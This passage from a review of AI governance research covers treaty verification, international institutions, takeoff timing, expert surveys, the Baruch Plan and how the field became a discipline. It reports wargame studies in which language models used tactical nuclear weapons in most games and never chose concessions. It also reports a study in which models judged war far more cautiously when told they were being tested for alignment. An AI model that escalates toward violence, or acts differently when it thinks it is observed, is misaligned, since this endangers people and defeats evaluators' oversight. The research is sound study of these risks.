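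| Type of agreement | Verifiable now? | Verifiable after five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the giver tolerates the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating what data centres do | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

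### Which assumptions have held up

Vaynman and Volpe disagree with the verification researchers less than they seem to. Harack and colleagues also think that rules for AI weapons would be very hard to verify. The main difference is that Harack and colleagues want to govern how people build AI, starting with the chips. A treaty that limited everyone's large training runs would not require inspectors to tell military from civilian projects. But governments would have to give up some civilian benefits, and they would still worry about exposing secrets.

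Evidence from 2026 suggests that the second problem can be at least partly solved. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined inspected code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data to one another. This weakens Vaynman and Volpe's claim that effective inspection would probably require disclosing algorithms and training data. But Harack doubts that today's technology could withstand a determined attack by the United States or China, so the demonstration is stronger evidence about auditing companies than about auditing militaries.

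Older methods have limits too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which would look for active deception, are not yet feasible. Even with full access, inspectors might not be able to interpret what they found. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can take physical measurements, while AI experts have no comparable way of detecting a harmful outcome in advance.

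The assumption that chips are easy to count holds best for large data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) leaves consumer graphics chips out of its analysis, and Harack and colleagues warn that the best of these are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

Counting also becomes less useful as algorithms improve. If better algorithms are worth a threefold increase in computing power each year, roughly the rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, then after three years a fixed limit on computing power would permit training that once needed 27 times as much. A treaty might therefore have to limit research as well as hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors could check compliance with such limits, and acknowledges that this work might also help evaders.

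Vaynman and Volpe's assumptions about AI leads have a mixed record. They expected the United States and China to stay close, and the gap between the two countries' best public models has narrowed. They also expected breakthroughs to be fairly visible, but METR's assessment of Anthropic was heavily redacted, which suggests that outsiders may still miss a lot.

### Proposed institutions

IR scholars use "regime" to mean the shared rules and expectations that govern an area of world politics. Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that self-interested states create regimes because regimes make deals easier to negotiate and cheating easier to discover. John Mearsheimer replied in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions mostly reflect the interests of the strongest states. On either view, an institution that limited frontier AI would need support from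 both the United States and China.

An agency like the IAEA could inspect data centres and report violations. This model is the most suitable for enforcing a limit on training, but it also depends the most on verification technology that is still unfinished.

A scientific panel, like the one that reports to governments on climate change, would require much less of its members. Without access to anyone's secrets, it could reduce disagreements about how powerful AI is likely to become. That might prevent a war caused by a false belief, but would not solve the commitment problem. A panel that convinced governments AGI was close could even start the sprint that Levin and Maas fear.

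States could also build advanced AI together in a joint laboratory. Harack and colleagues consider pooled projects highly verifiable because members can see from the inside how the project uses their contributions. They cite the European Coal and Steel Community as a precedent, through which France, West Germany and four other countries put the raw materials of war under a common authority. A joint laboratory would reduce the danger of a race much more if it were the only place where the riskiest research was done, but an inspection agency would then have to check that no member had a secret project at home.

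AI governance currently looks most like a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no clear centre. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) applies this term to AI in setting out a research agenda. It cites a count of 166 AI governance initiatives by international organisations from 2015 to 2021, compared with 154 by national authorities. With many institutions, willing countries can act without waiting for the rest. But a reluctant government can choose whichever forum has the weakest requirements, and no one is responsible for issues that no institution covers.

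### Why states sign agreements and keep them

Robert Axelrod showed in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) that rivals can cooperate without a world government if they expect to meet again and can punish cheating. James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that the longer states expect an agreement to last, the more reason they have to keep it, but also the more reason to hold out for better terms. A treaty on superintelligence might settle the distribution of power for good, so both sides could bargain very hard. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* credits Thomas Schelling with describing a similar tension between shared gains and each side's wish for the best deal, and notes that verification matters only once adversaries are open to a deal.

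Most states keep most of their treaties, but George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned in 1996 that this may be because many treaties require little that states would not do anyway. A serious limit on AI would require much more of them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank, argues that the US government often overlooks violations to protect the arms control process. If that is true, better detection won't deter much cheating, because a rival will expect to go unpunished.

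Others are more hopeful. According to an article in War on the Rocks, states have agreed on arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones, and people often misunderstand the effects of violations. Jane Vaynman argues in a new book, *Enemies in Agreement*, that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible, according to New Books Network. Today's hostility between the United States and China is therefore weak evidence about what they might sign in five years.

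### What exists in 2026

So far, governments have mostly built institutions that need little or no inspection. OECD members agreed on principles for AI in 2019, and UNESCO adopted recommendations on the ethics of AI in 2021. An international network of AI safety institutes began work in 2024, but China was not a founding member. In 2025, the UN General Assembly decided to set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue between governments.

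Europe has gone further, with binding law. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The Council of Europe also has a treaty on AI and human rights. But the AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and the treaty does not cover national defence. In the best-known agreement on military AI between the United States and China, Presidents Biden and Xi stated in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement has no provision for verification.

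No international body inspects data centres to enforce a limit on training, and no joint laboratory has a monopoly on dangerous research. The dead-zone theory would predict this, but we would see much the same if governments did not yet think AI dangerous enough to justify such measures. *How to Catch a GPU* and similar papers can't settle which explanation is right, because they examine whether verification is technically feasible, not whether governments want it.

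### How much time a takeoff leaves

The United States and the Soviet Union took two and a half years to negotiate their first treaties limiting nuclear forces, which they signed in 1972. New START, signed in 2010, took about a year, and its negotiators had decades of earlier agreements to draw on. If AI's task horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold in one year and more than 300-fold in two and a half. Limits that seemed strict when talks began could be useless by the time anyone signed. The side pulling ahead would also have a reason to stall.

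A faster takeoff also leaves less time to catch a cheater. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 a month to each side, racing in secret while the other holds back is worth 4, and an open race is worth 2. Each side values next month's benefits at 90% of this month's, and an open race begins once cheating is discovered. Cheating is then the better choice only if it stays hidden for at least seven months. If a faster takeoff doubles the value of racing in secret to 8, two months of secrecy are enough. If a two-month lead would be decisive, the other side might never be able to respond.

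A takeoff lasting a decade or more would leave time for Baker's approach of starting with a weak system and strengthening it. In a takeoff lasting months, governments could use only the equipment they had already installed. Harack and colleagues assume five years of serious effort. If governments had begun when the report came out in 2025, that effort would have ended around 2030, by which time Patel expects AI to match the best human experts. Governments therefore have reason to build chip registers and a neutral data centre before they know whether they want a treaty.

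Alarm can speed up arms control negotiations. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to agree to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had been discussing a ban for years, and they left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. A frightening event during an AI takeoff might also lead to a quick agreement, but probably only on things that governments already knew how to check.

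## Surveys, historical cases and simulated crises as evidence

No government has yet negotiated a treaty on superintelligence or gone to war over it. Social scientists who study these possibilities therefore have to use indirect evidence. They can survey people about what they expect, examine how governments handled earlier technologies, or simulate a crisis as a game.

### Asking AI researchers

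In mid-2016 a team that included Dafoe and Baobao Zhang, both then political scientists at Yale, wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the answers of the 352 who replied. The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each researcher gave three pairs of dates and probabilities, and the team fitted a curve to each set. The average of the curves gave a 50% chance that machines would reach this point within 45 years.

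Respondents also estimated how likely machines were to be vastly better than humans at everything within two years of passing that milestone. The median answer was 10%, so the typical researcher thought a fast takeoff was possible but unlikely.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 replies to the same questions, asked in autumn 2023. Respondents as a group gave the milestone an even chance of arriving by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. Their answers about takeoff had barely changed. The median probability of vastly superhuman AI was still 10% within two years of the milestone, and 60% within thirty.

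These results depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the 2023 team asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the forecast date was 2116 rather than 2047, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Respondents who gave a probability for each of several years put the milestone 34 years away, while those who gave a year for each of several probabilities put it 17 years away. That difference is larger than the change in the forecast over the year in which ChatGPT became famous.

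The results also depend on who replies, and only 15% of the people invited in 2023 took part. In 2016 the team compared respondents with a sample of people who had ignored the invitation, and found little difference in seniority, citations, gender or country. But *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), on a similar 2019 survey, found that respondents had less-cited work and were more likely to be academics than non-respondents. Researchers inside AI companies, who see the newest systems first, may therefore be under-represented. The invitation can also attract a particular kind of person. For an earlier survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Vincent Müller told experts that the results would appear in a book called *Superintelligence*. Grace and colleagues did not mention the subject in their 2016 invitation.

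Even a perfect sample of AI researchers might forecast badly. Dafoe warned in a footnote to his 2018 agenda that these forecasts were not "especially reliable", since the respondents were not experts in forecasting or in the broad development of AI. One of the 2023 forecasts can already be checked. Respondents thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, ten years longer than to wire a new house. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) describes how the mathematician Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude solved the most famous of those problems three years after the survey. Alpöge guided the search, so the match with the survey's milestone is not exact, and one early success doesn't discredit a whole set of forecasts. But anyone who relies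 on the 10% figure for a fast takeoff is trusting the same group's judgement on a harder question.

### Asking the public and foreign-policy experts

Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 and published the results in 2019 as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. They found that 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it, while 82% thought that robots and AI needed careful management. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that by 2028 machines would outperform the typical person at almost all economically relevant tasks. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had given only a 10% chance of reaching a stricter milestone within nine years.

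These polls are weak evidence that the public forecasts better than the experts, because many respondents had probably never considered the question before, and a guess near 50% can simply mean "I don't know". Such polls are more useful as evidence of the political pressure on governments. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* cites a March 2026 poll in which 74% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. That question differs from the ones asked in 2018, so comparing the two polls can't show whether opinion has shifted. Pollsters would have to keep asking the same question to spot the "AI Sputnik" that Dafoe wondered about.

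Brandt and Segal surveyed experts for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) about the world in 2035. They collected 362 responses, 237 of them complete, between April and June 2026. The experts split almost evenly on the spread of frontier AI, with 54% expecting many countries and organisations to be able to build it and 46% expecting only a few. They agreed much more about governance, with over 80% expecting it to be fragmented. More than 70% thought a serious accident would make governance more coherent, and 53% thought a conflict between the United States and China would fragment it further. In a companion article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal add that 75% expected companies and other non-state actors to gain leverage over states.

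The even split is less informative than it looks, because respondents to CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, answered by moving a slider with only its two ends defined, as "2-3 actors" and "dozens". Someone who expected eight actors had to guess where to put the marker. Brandt and Segal nevertheless describe everyone on the concentrated side as expecting two or three. Most respondents did have a clear leaning, since only 10% chose a score between 40 and 60.

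The sample is a bigger problem, because the headline figure depends on the age mix of the members who responded. CFR recruited its own members and those of partner institutes, and 84% of those who gave a location were in North America. Of those who gave their age, 41% were 65 or older. Only 32% of that group expected concentration, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49. Leaving out the oldest group reverses the result, with about 57% of respondents aged 35 to 64 expecting concentration.

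The pessimism about governance is probably more robust. In an expert survey run from Japan, The Genron NPO (2026) found that 66.6% were concerned about unregulated competition in AI and growing division, although it asked a different question.

Surveys like these are better evidence about what people believe now than about what will happen in 2035. Beliefs matter to the theory of preventive war because a government acts on the power shift it expects. But the most important beliefs are those of a few leaders in Washington and Beijing, who don't answer surveys.

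### The Baruch Plan

Historical cases let researchers study what leaders did when the stakes were real. The case AI governance researchers cite most is the 1946 attempt to put nuclear energy under international control. The historian Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe examined it in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), which covers 1944 to 1951.

The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations, added a condition that no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten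 votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that radical schemes can gain broad support, even among hard-headed officials, when a technology is frightening enough, though that support may be shallow or cynical. Secrecy mattered greatly and may have done harm. Scientists had influence but needed political skill to use it. Policy looked more like muddling through than grand strategy, which is a concern for any AI plan that depends on governments taking many careful steps in the right order.

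The Baruch Plan is a reasonable case to choose, since no other government has offered to hand over such a powerful technology while it held a monopoly. But a single failure with many possible causes can support almost any lesson. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in 1945 to build a bomb and may never have intended to stop it. The order of the steps also created a commitment problem, because the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory while the Americans still had their bombs. Baruch's rule on vetoes and the prospect of foreign inspectors in a closed society made agreement harder too. A less intrusive way of checking data centres might rescue a deal on AI if inspection was the main obstacle in the Soviet case, but it might not if the main obstacle was Stalin's ambition.

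### How much a few cases can support

In her 2019 thesis, *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?*, Jade Leung looked for a general pattern in the life cycles of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States. She chose these technologies because, like AI, they had both wide economic uses and strategic value. In her model, the state, firms and researchers each have goals, resources and constraints, and they cooperate or clash as these change. She found that the model captured much of the technologies' history.

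She then used it to make predictions, which is unusual in this field and makes her work easier to check. She expected legislation to constrain AI firms more, governments to press them to serve national defence, and researchers to lose political influence despite the employee protests of the time. She also expected the state to gain control over AI through tools such as export controls. The American limits on chip sales and the EU's AI Act fit these predictions fairly well. CFR's respondents instead expect AI companies to gain power at the expense of governments. Both could be partly right, since a government can restrict a company's exports and still depend on its expertise.

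Three cases can't establish a general law. If Leung's pattern held for only half of all strategic technologies, three chosen at random would still all fit it one time in eight. Her cases were also neither random nor independent, because the same government dealt with all three, partly in the same decades. They can't show whether the pattern would hold in China, where firms and the state have a different relationship. And a model with three actors, each with changing goals and resources, can be made to fit many histories after the fact. Ding's theory about the spread of technology also rests on few cases, because there have been so few industrial revolutions.

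Historians can fairly defend case studies as a way to discover how something happens, because minutes and letters can show why a government acted, which a correlation across a hundred technologies could not. To learn how often it happens, researchers need more cases, including technologies that nobody found alarming at the time.

### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Researchers also disagree about whether nuclear weapons are the right comparison. In *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), Matthijs Maas argued that nuclear history holds useful lessons despite the differences. States have sometimes slowed or avoided arms races, and small communities of experts helped them do so. Baker draws on the same history for his advice on inspections.

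On the other side, Ding and Dafoe compare AI to electricity, and Vaynman and Volpe think an AI version of the nuclear inspectorate would expose too many secrets. Governments built the first atomic bombs, while companies build frontier AI. Uranium is scarce and radioactive, and a nuclear test is hard to miss, whereas an AI model can be copied, and it can be tested without outsiders noticing.

Different lessons from nuclear weapons depend on different features of those weapons and their history, so arguing over whether AI is "like" them in general is of little use. Rivals can quarrel over who should disarm first whenever a lead is dangerous and no authority stands above them, so that quarrel could easily recur with AI. Methods for tracking uranium depend on its being a scarce physical ingredient, and advanced chips are only a partial substitute. A researcher who borrows a nuclear lesson should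 name the feature that produced it and check that AI has it too.

The nuclear analogy can also influence other kinds of evidence. In the CFR survey, 43% of respondents thought a binding treaty would concentrate AI in fewer hands. Brandt and Segal suspect that these respondents were picturing a Cold War agreement to stop the spread of weapons. If so, their answers draw partly on nuclear history, and we should not count them as separate support for its lessons.

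### Language models as national leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash act out nuclear crises in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. In each game, two fictional states, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, faced one of seven crises.

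On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Both sides moved at the same time, and at nuclear levels there was a 5 to 15% chance that an accident would make an action more extreme than the one the model chose.

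Models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. When one side used nuclear weapons, the other backed down only 14% or 18% of the time (Payne gives both figures). GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight with a deadline. However, each deadline came with its own story, which may explain some of the change.

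Two of the crises were about power transition theory, the idea that war is likely when a rising challenger catches up with the dominant state. Payne concludes that the games validate the theory's core predictions. The table compares the evidence for this conclusion with what the game had already supplied.

| Prediction | Evidence that Payne cites | What the game supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Rising powers take risks | Aggressors escalated faster | State A was always the aggressor, even in the crisis where it was the declining power |
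| Declining powers fight for their status | Their leaders worried about credibility worldwide | The prompt warned them that looking weak would speed up their decline |
| States seize a closing opportunity | Models reasoned this way in every power-transition game | Models attributed the idea to their instructions |
| States act before the balance shifts | Models reasoned this way in every power-transition game | The published rules don't make the rising state stronger over time |

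Claude, for example, wrote that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again" and decided to press its advantage. This shows that it followed its brief. A test of the theory would have left that statement out of the scenario and checked whether the model inferred that time was short.

The scoring has a similar flaw. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, so a more restrained player lost ground whether or not its rival meant to exploit that restraint. Payne nonetheless treats GPT-5.2's defeats as confirming the realist claim that rivals exploit restraint. Another prompt told both players that survival required "decisive nuclear action", which makes nuclear use in that crisis less surprising.

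### Theory or echo

The models' training data includes decades of writing about deterrence, including the theories that the games are supposed to test. Even with neutral prompts, a model that refers to credibility and windows of opportunity may therefore be repeating Thomas Schelling's arguments rather than providing independent evidence for them.

Payne answers part of this objection by arguing that the three models should have behaved alike if Cold War associations had determined the results. Instead, they behaved very differently with the same prompts, and their styles persisted when they swapped sides. This shows that the prompts didn't fully determine the results. But companies train their models differently, and two models can reproduce ideas from the same literature in different ways.

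Other experiments suggest that small changes of context can greatly alter what researchers conclude about how models judge war. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. He varied five facts about the war independently, which gave 32 combinations, and collected 12,800 answers. Adding one sentence, which told the model it was "tested for alignment with human values", cut the average from 20.7 to 7.3. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models, while with it, civilian deaths had the largest effect on those of 12.

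Language may matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran every game in English and asks whether the associations of another language could make models more restrained. If they could, that would suggest the models draw on what people have written about nuclear weapons in that language as well as on the logic of the crisis.

AI models have also escalated in other researchers' games. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which eight AI-run countries started from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tested were prone to sudden escalation. This makes it less likely that Payne's rules alone explain the escalation. But the models in these studies learned from many of the same texts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

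None of this matters much if the aim is to find out how AI would behave as an adviser. A general who consults a model also gets its borrowed ideas, and a tendency to escalate is dangerous wherever it came from. For that purpose, the games are direct evidence about the models that played, although newer models may act differently.

A researcher could test a theory of war using a prediction that language models can't easily copy, such as one from Fearon's bargaining model. In the earlier worked example, a sudden shift in power could make an attack worthwhile, but the same shift spread over eight equal steps never did. An experimenter could describe both situations in the same plain words, without mentioning rising powers or closing windows of opportunity, and change only the numbers. A language model that merely repeats familiar phrases should then respond to both cases in the same way.

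Success would still show only that the model can follow Fearon's reasoning. To learn whether governments follow it, researchers would have to run the same game with experienced officials and compare the results. Such comparisons have been discouraging so far. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and others in which language models were significantly more aggressive than human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

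## How far AI governance has become an academic discipline

Researchers who survey AI experts, study the Baruch Plan or have language models act out nuclear crises can all say they work on AI governance. They share a subject, but members of a discipline also share questions and methods. A discipline also has its own journals, handbooks, university posts, degrees and professional associations, and its members broadly agree on what counts as good work, even when they reject the conclusions. By late 2026, AI governance had mostly acquired the features that are quickest to create.

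### Journals, handbooks and posts

Cambridge University Press now publishes a journal for the field, Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance, which opened in January 2025 with the issue *Comparative Perspectives on the Regulation of Large Language Models* (Ebers and Poncibò, 2025). The journal's *Aims & scope* page lists law, regulation, ethics and accountability. According to *Submitting your materials*, though, authors can submit a paper only if a guest editor invites them or has issued an open call on a particular theme. A scholar with a new study of nuclear inspections may therefore have to wait for a suitable theme or submit it to another discipline's journal.

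*The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2024) collects the field's knowledge in more than 970 pages. Its editors include political scientists, an economist and a philosopher. Rendall and colleagues cite its chapter on international politics, by Amelia Arsenault and Sarah Kreps, for the hope that AI will help leaders avoid misjudgements and the fear that it will lead two rivals to each expect victory. Both effects are plausible, but a mature discipline would also have evidence about when each is stronger.

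Professional bodies took up the subject in earnest in 2025. That year the American Political Science Association (APSA) published a notice, *International Politics of AI*, inviting scholars to join a research group at its online meeting in April. In the autumn it created a task force on AI and politics, and it posted draft chapters of the task force's report between April and June 2026 (APSA 2026). The report's *Introduction* (2026) lists national security and international relations among its topics, alongside democracy, jobs, public opinion and the teaching of political science. A task force is temporary, however, while a standing section lasts longer and helps shape the association's annual meeting. The political theory section, for example, has its own call for papers in APSA's *2026 Division Calls*.

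Most people still enter AI governance from another discipline, and GovAI's fellowships are closer to a common training than any degree is. This mix of backgrounds gives the field a useful range of skills, but it also means that departments of politics, law or computer science use their own standards to decide who gets a permanent job.

### Unclear boundaries and rival terms

*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review by Matthijs Maas, shows how hard it is to say what belongs to the field. Maas sorts research into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies who could do something about it and how, and work that recommends policies. He includes studies that are not about AI if they help answer one of the field's questions, and he chooses not to enforce strict boundaries. This is sensible in a young field, but it leaves no clear test for whether a study belongs.

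The vocabulary is unsettled too. Maas lists a dozen terms for advanced AI, including "strong AI", "human-level AI", "highly capable foundation models" and "AI+". Some are near synonyms and others describe different systems, so two scholars can disagree about when advanced AI will arrive simply because they mean different things by it.

"Governance" is just as ambiguous. Maas is interested in laws, norms and institutions that help the world choose what role advanced AI will play. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) quotes a definition that covers the rules and tools an organisation uses to keep its AI in line with its strategy, the law and ethical principles. A hospital that checks its diagnostic software and a diplomat who negotiates a limit on training runs are both doing AI governance, but their work might have little in common.

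Maas estimates that his review captures at best about 70% of the work on many of its questions, partly because much of the important research is unpublished. Newcomers may therefore repeat work that insiders have already read and rejected, and outsiders can't check the unpublished arguments.

### Several literatures under one name

At least five groups of researchers use the name or work on closely related questions.

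| Literature | Typical question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme risks | How can people avoid war or loss of control during a takeoff? | Formal models, historical cases, forecasts |
| Global governance | Why do international rules on AI take the form they do, and are they fair? | Treaties, counts of initiatives, political philosophy |
| Public policy | How should governments regulate AI that people already use? | Laws, policy documents, survey experiments |
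| AI ethics and law | Whom does AI harm, and who is responsible? | Studies of working systems, legal analysis |
| Military AI | How does AI change weapons, command and war? | Wargames, military doctrine, recent conflicts |

Tallberg and colleagues proposed the global governance agenda in 2023 because they found existing work mostly descriptive or aimed at policymakers. They wanted political scientists to go beyond listing the rules and explain how power, interests, ideas and private actors had shaped them. They also distinguished three ways rules can develop. Lawyers can reinterpret an old rule to cover AI, as they might apply the laws of war to autonomous weapons. Governments can amend an existing treaty, as they did in 2015 by adding provisions on automated vehicles to a 1968 convention on road traffic. They can also write new rules, such as the EU's AI Act.

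The other half of the agenda is normative and concerns what the rules ought to be. Tallberg and colleagues ask whether the procedures for making global rules are democratic and whether the results are just. A treaty between Washington and Beijing might prevent a war and still be undemocratic and unjust if nobody else had a say in it. Researchers who study takeoff seldom address these questions, although Dafoe invited political theorists to do so in his 2018 agenda.

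In 2022, a special issue of a European public policy journal dealt mostly with more immediate problems. In it, Mark Nitzberg and John Zysman argued that it was too early to worry about governing AGI, and that governments should concentrate on the dominant digital platforms. The case for regulating platforms still stands, but the advice to leave AGI for later now looks mistaken. Sönke Ehret studied public attitudes to algorithms, where claims can be tested more directly than is usually possible in research on takeoff. Ehret asked people in Chile, China, Germany, India and the United Kingdom to compare pairs of imaginary algorithms and choose which to prohibit. In all five countries, people were more willing to ban an algorithm that threatened jobs or took data without consent.

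Research on military AI has its own specialists and its own problems with definitions. When Tallberg and colleagues wrote, diplomats discussing lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations had agreed only on a preliminary definition of them. Nadibaidze and Lingevicius (2026) bring the military and regulatory literatures closer together by examining the actors and norms involved in both. Their work appears in *Geopolitics of AI Governance*, a collection from the Center for War Studies in Denmark.

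### What counting papers can show

Kim and colleagues searched a large database of academic publications in October 2024. They found more than 220,000 studies on AI, of which about 6,000, or less than 3%, also mentioned governance or regulation. That share is probably too high, because a search for "regulation" also returns papers on other subjects. When they narrowed the search to the kinds of AI that the EU's AI Act restricts, they discarded 490 of 1,048 results as irrelevant.

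One review covers 510 studies, the largest group of which is about education. Its search terms came from the AI Act, which doesn't cover purely military systems, so these figures don't measure how much scholars write about war or takeoff. But they show that a large part of AI governance research has no connection with either. *Artificial Intelligence in Public Sector Governance* examines another 263 articles, on governments' own use of AI, and finds that this literature is scattered across law, computer science, public administration and other fields.

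The divide between AI safety and AI ethics has received the most careful measurement. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from 12 computing conferences and kept the 6,442 that concerned safety or ethics. Only 9.5% of these used keywords from both fields. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between two authors from the same field, and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two.

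The divide may be less sharp than it looks in these figures. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both sides. Roytburg and Miller's percentages match a calculation that leaves these authors out or assigns each to one camp. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which covers 3,555 papers, also finds several research problems shared by the two communities, although ethics researchers mostly study harms AI has already caused and safety researchers mostly try to anticipate new ones.

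Both studies focus more on technical research than on political science. But the split matters to governance, because a regulator who consults only one community will probably hear about only some of the risks. Roytburg and Miller see the same split in policy frameworks and safety benchmarks.

### Why mainstream political science came late

Some political scientists were working on takeoff by 2016, but the discipline as a whole took it up much later. Rendall and colleagues say that IR scholars have focused "overwhelmingly" on narrow AI. Gunitsky wrote in September 2026 that he had seen "almost nobody in my field" ask what a threat to the whole species would do to world politics. CNAS (2026) says AGI's effect on US-China competition has also received comparatively little rigorous attention. None of them counted publications, and people introducing their own work have a reason to emphasise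 the gap it fills. Still, they agree despite approaching the subject from different directions.

One likely reason is that IR scholars are used to explaining things that have happened. They could study narrow AI through drones, targeting software and military budgets, but nobody could examine a superintelligence. A contributor to Inkstick's *What Does Artificial Intelligence Really Mean for Global Politics* advises caution about sweeping claims even for narrow AI, because its effects on war will depend on organisations and cultures as well as on the technology.

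Another reason is that few of them feel able to judge the forecasts. Weisiger says that, as a scholar of international security, he can't speak with confidence about how likely AGI is to arrive soon, so he discusses what would follow if it did. But a young scholar deciding whether to spend three years on the subject has to trust somebody's forecast, and the most prominent forecasts come from people who sell AI.

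Gunitsky suspects that many colleagues distrust those people, and thinks they are right to. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, whose title likens predictions about AGI to religious teachings about the end of the world, quotes OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman as saying that "the takeoff has started". Distrust of the people making such claims is reasonable, but it isn't evidence about whether the claims are true. Scholars now have outside measurements, such as METR's, which make it harder to dismiss the subject because of who is promoting it.

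### The books of 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the neglect was no longer general. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, well-known IR scholars, including James Fearon, argued directly about AGI. Perry World House then held a conference in October 2025, where academics met policymakers and technical experts. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (Perry World House, 2025) reports on the meeting.

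In July 2026, Johns Hopkins University Press published *Geopolitics of AI*, edited by the historian Hal Brands. Alnajar, reviewing it for the *Journal of Peace Research*, calls it the most serious single-volume account so far of AI's strategic stakes. Its 18 chapters take different positions on a common question, as a discipline's literature should. Brands argues that stability in an age of AGI would depend on American advantage. Mark Leonard replies in a later chapter that AI will become an ordinary commodity and that nobody's lead will last. Alnajar points out that Brands expects pioneers to be overtaken eventually but doesn't apply this to the United States.

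Some of the chapters could also change the theories. Jacquelyn Schneider uses experiments and wargames to argue that fear is much less likely to cause a pre-emptive attack than anger or overconfidence. Her result challenges the standard account of preventive war, in which a declining state attacks because it fears the future. However, a pre-emptive attack responds to a threat that looks immediate, whereas the threat behind a preventive war may be years away. Rendall and colleagues cite Jim Baker's chapter, among other works, for the idea that AGI might help states make binding commitments. That would weaken the commitment problem that makes sudden power shifts so dangerous.

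These books don't quite answer Gunitsky's question. He was asking about a danger to all states at once, while most of this work is about how AGI would affect rivalry between them, the part of the problem that most resembles what IR scholars already study.

### Closeness to companies and governments

Critics object that the field is too close to the people it studies. The RAND and Perry World House volume was commissioned, and its publisher advises governments. AI companies also produce their own IR analysis. Pruet and colleagues wrote a paper on international security for OpenAI, based partly on interviews with senior national security leaders. Those interviews are useful evidence, and many academics would struggle to get them. But a company that sells AI to governments has an interest in how those governments understand the threat.

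James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, makes a broader version of the complaint in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He argues that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. On this view, a forecast is also a bid for power, because politicians who believe it will defer to the forecaster.

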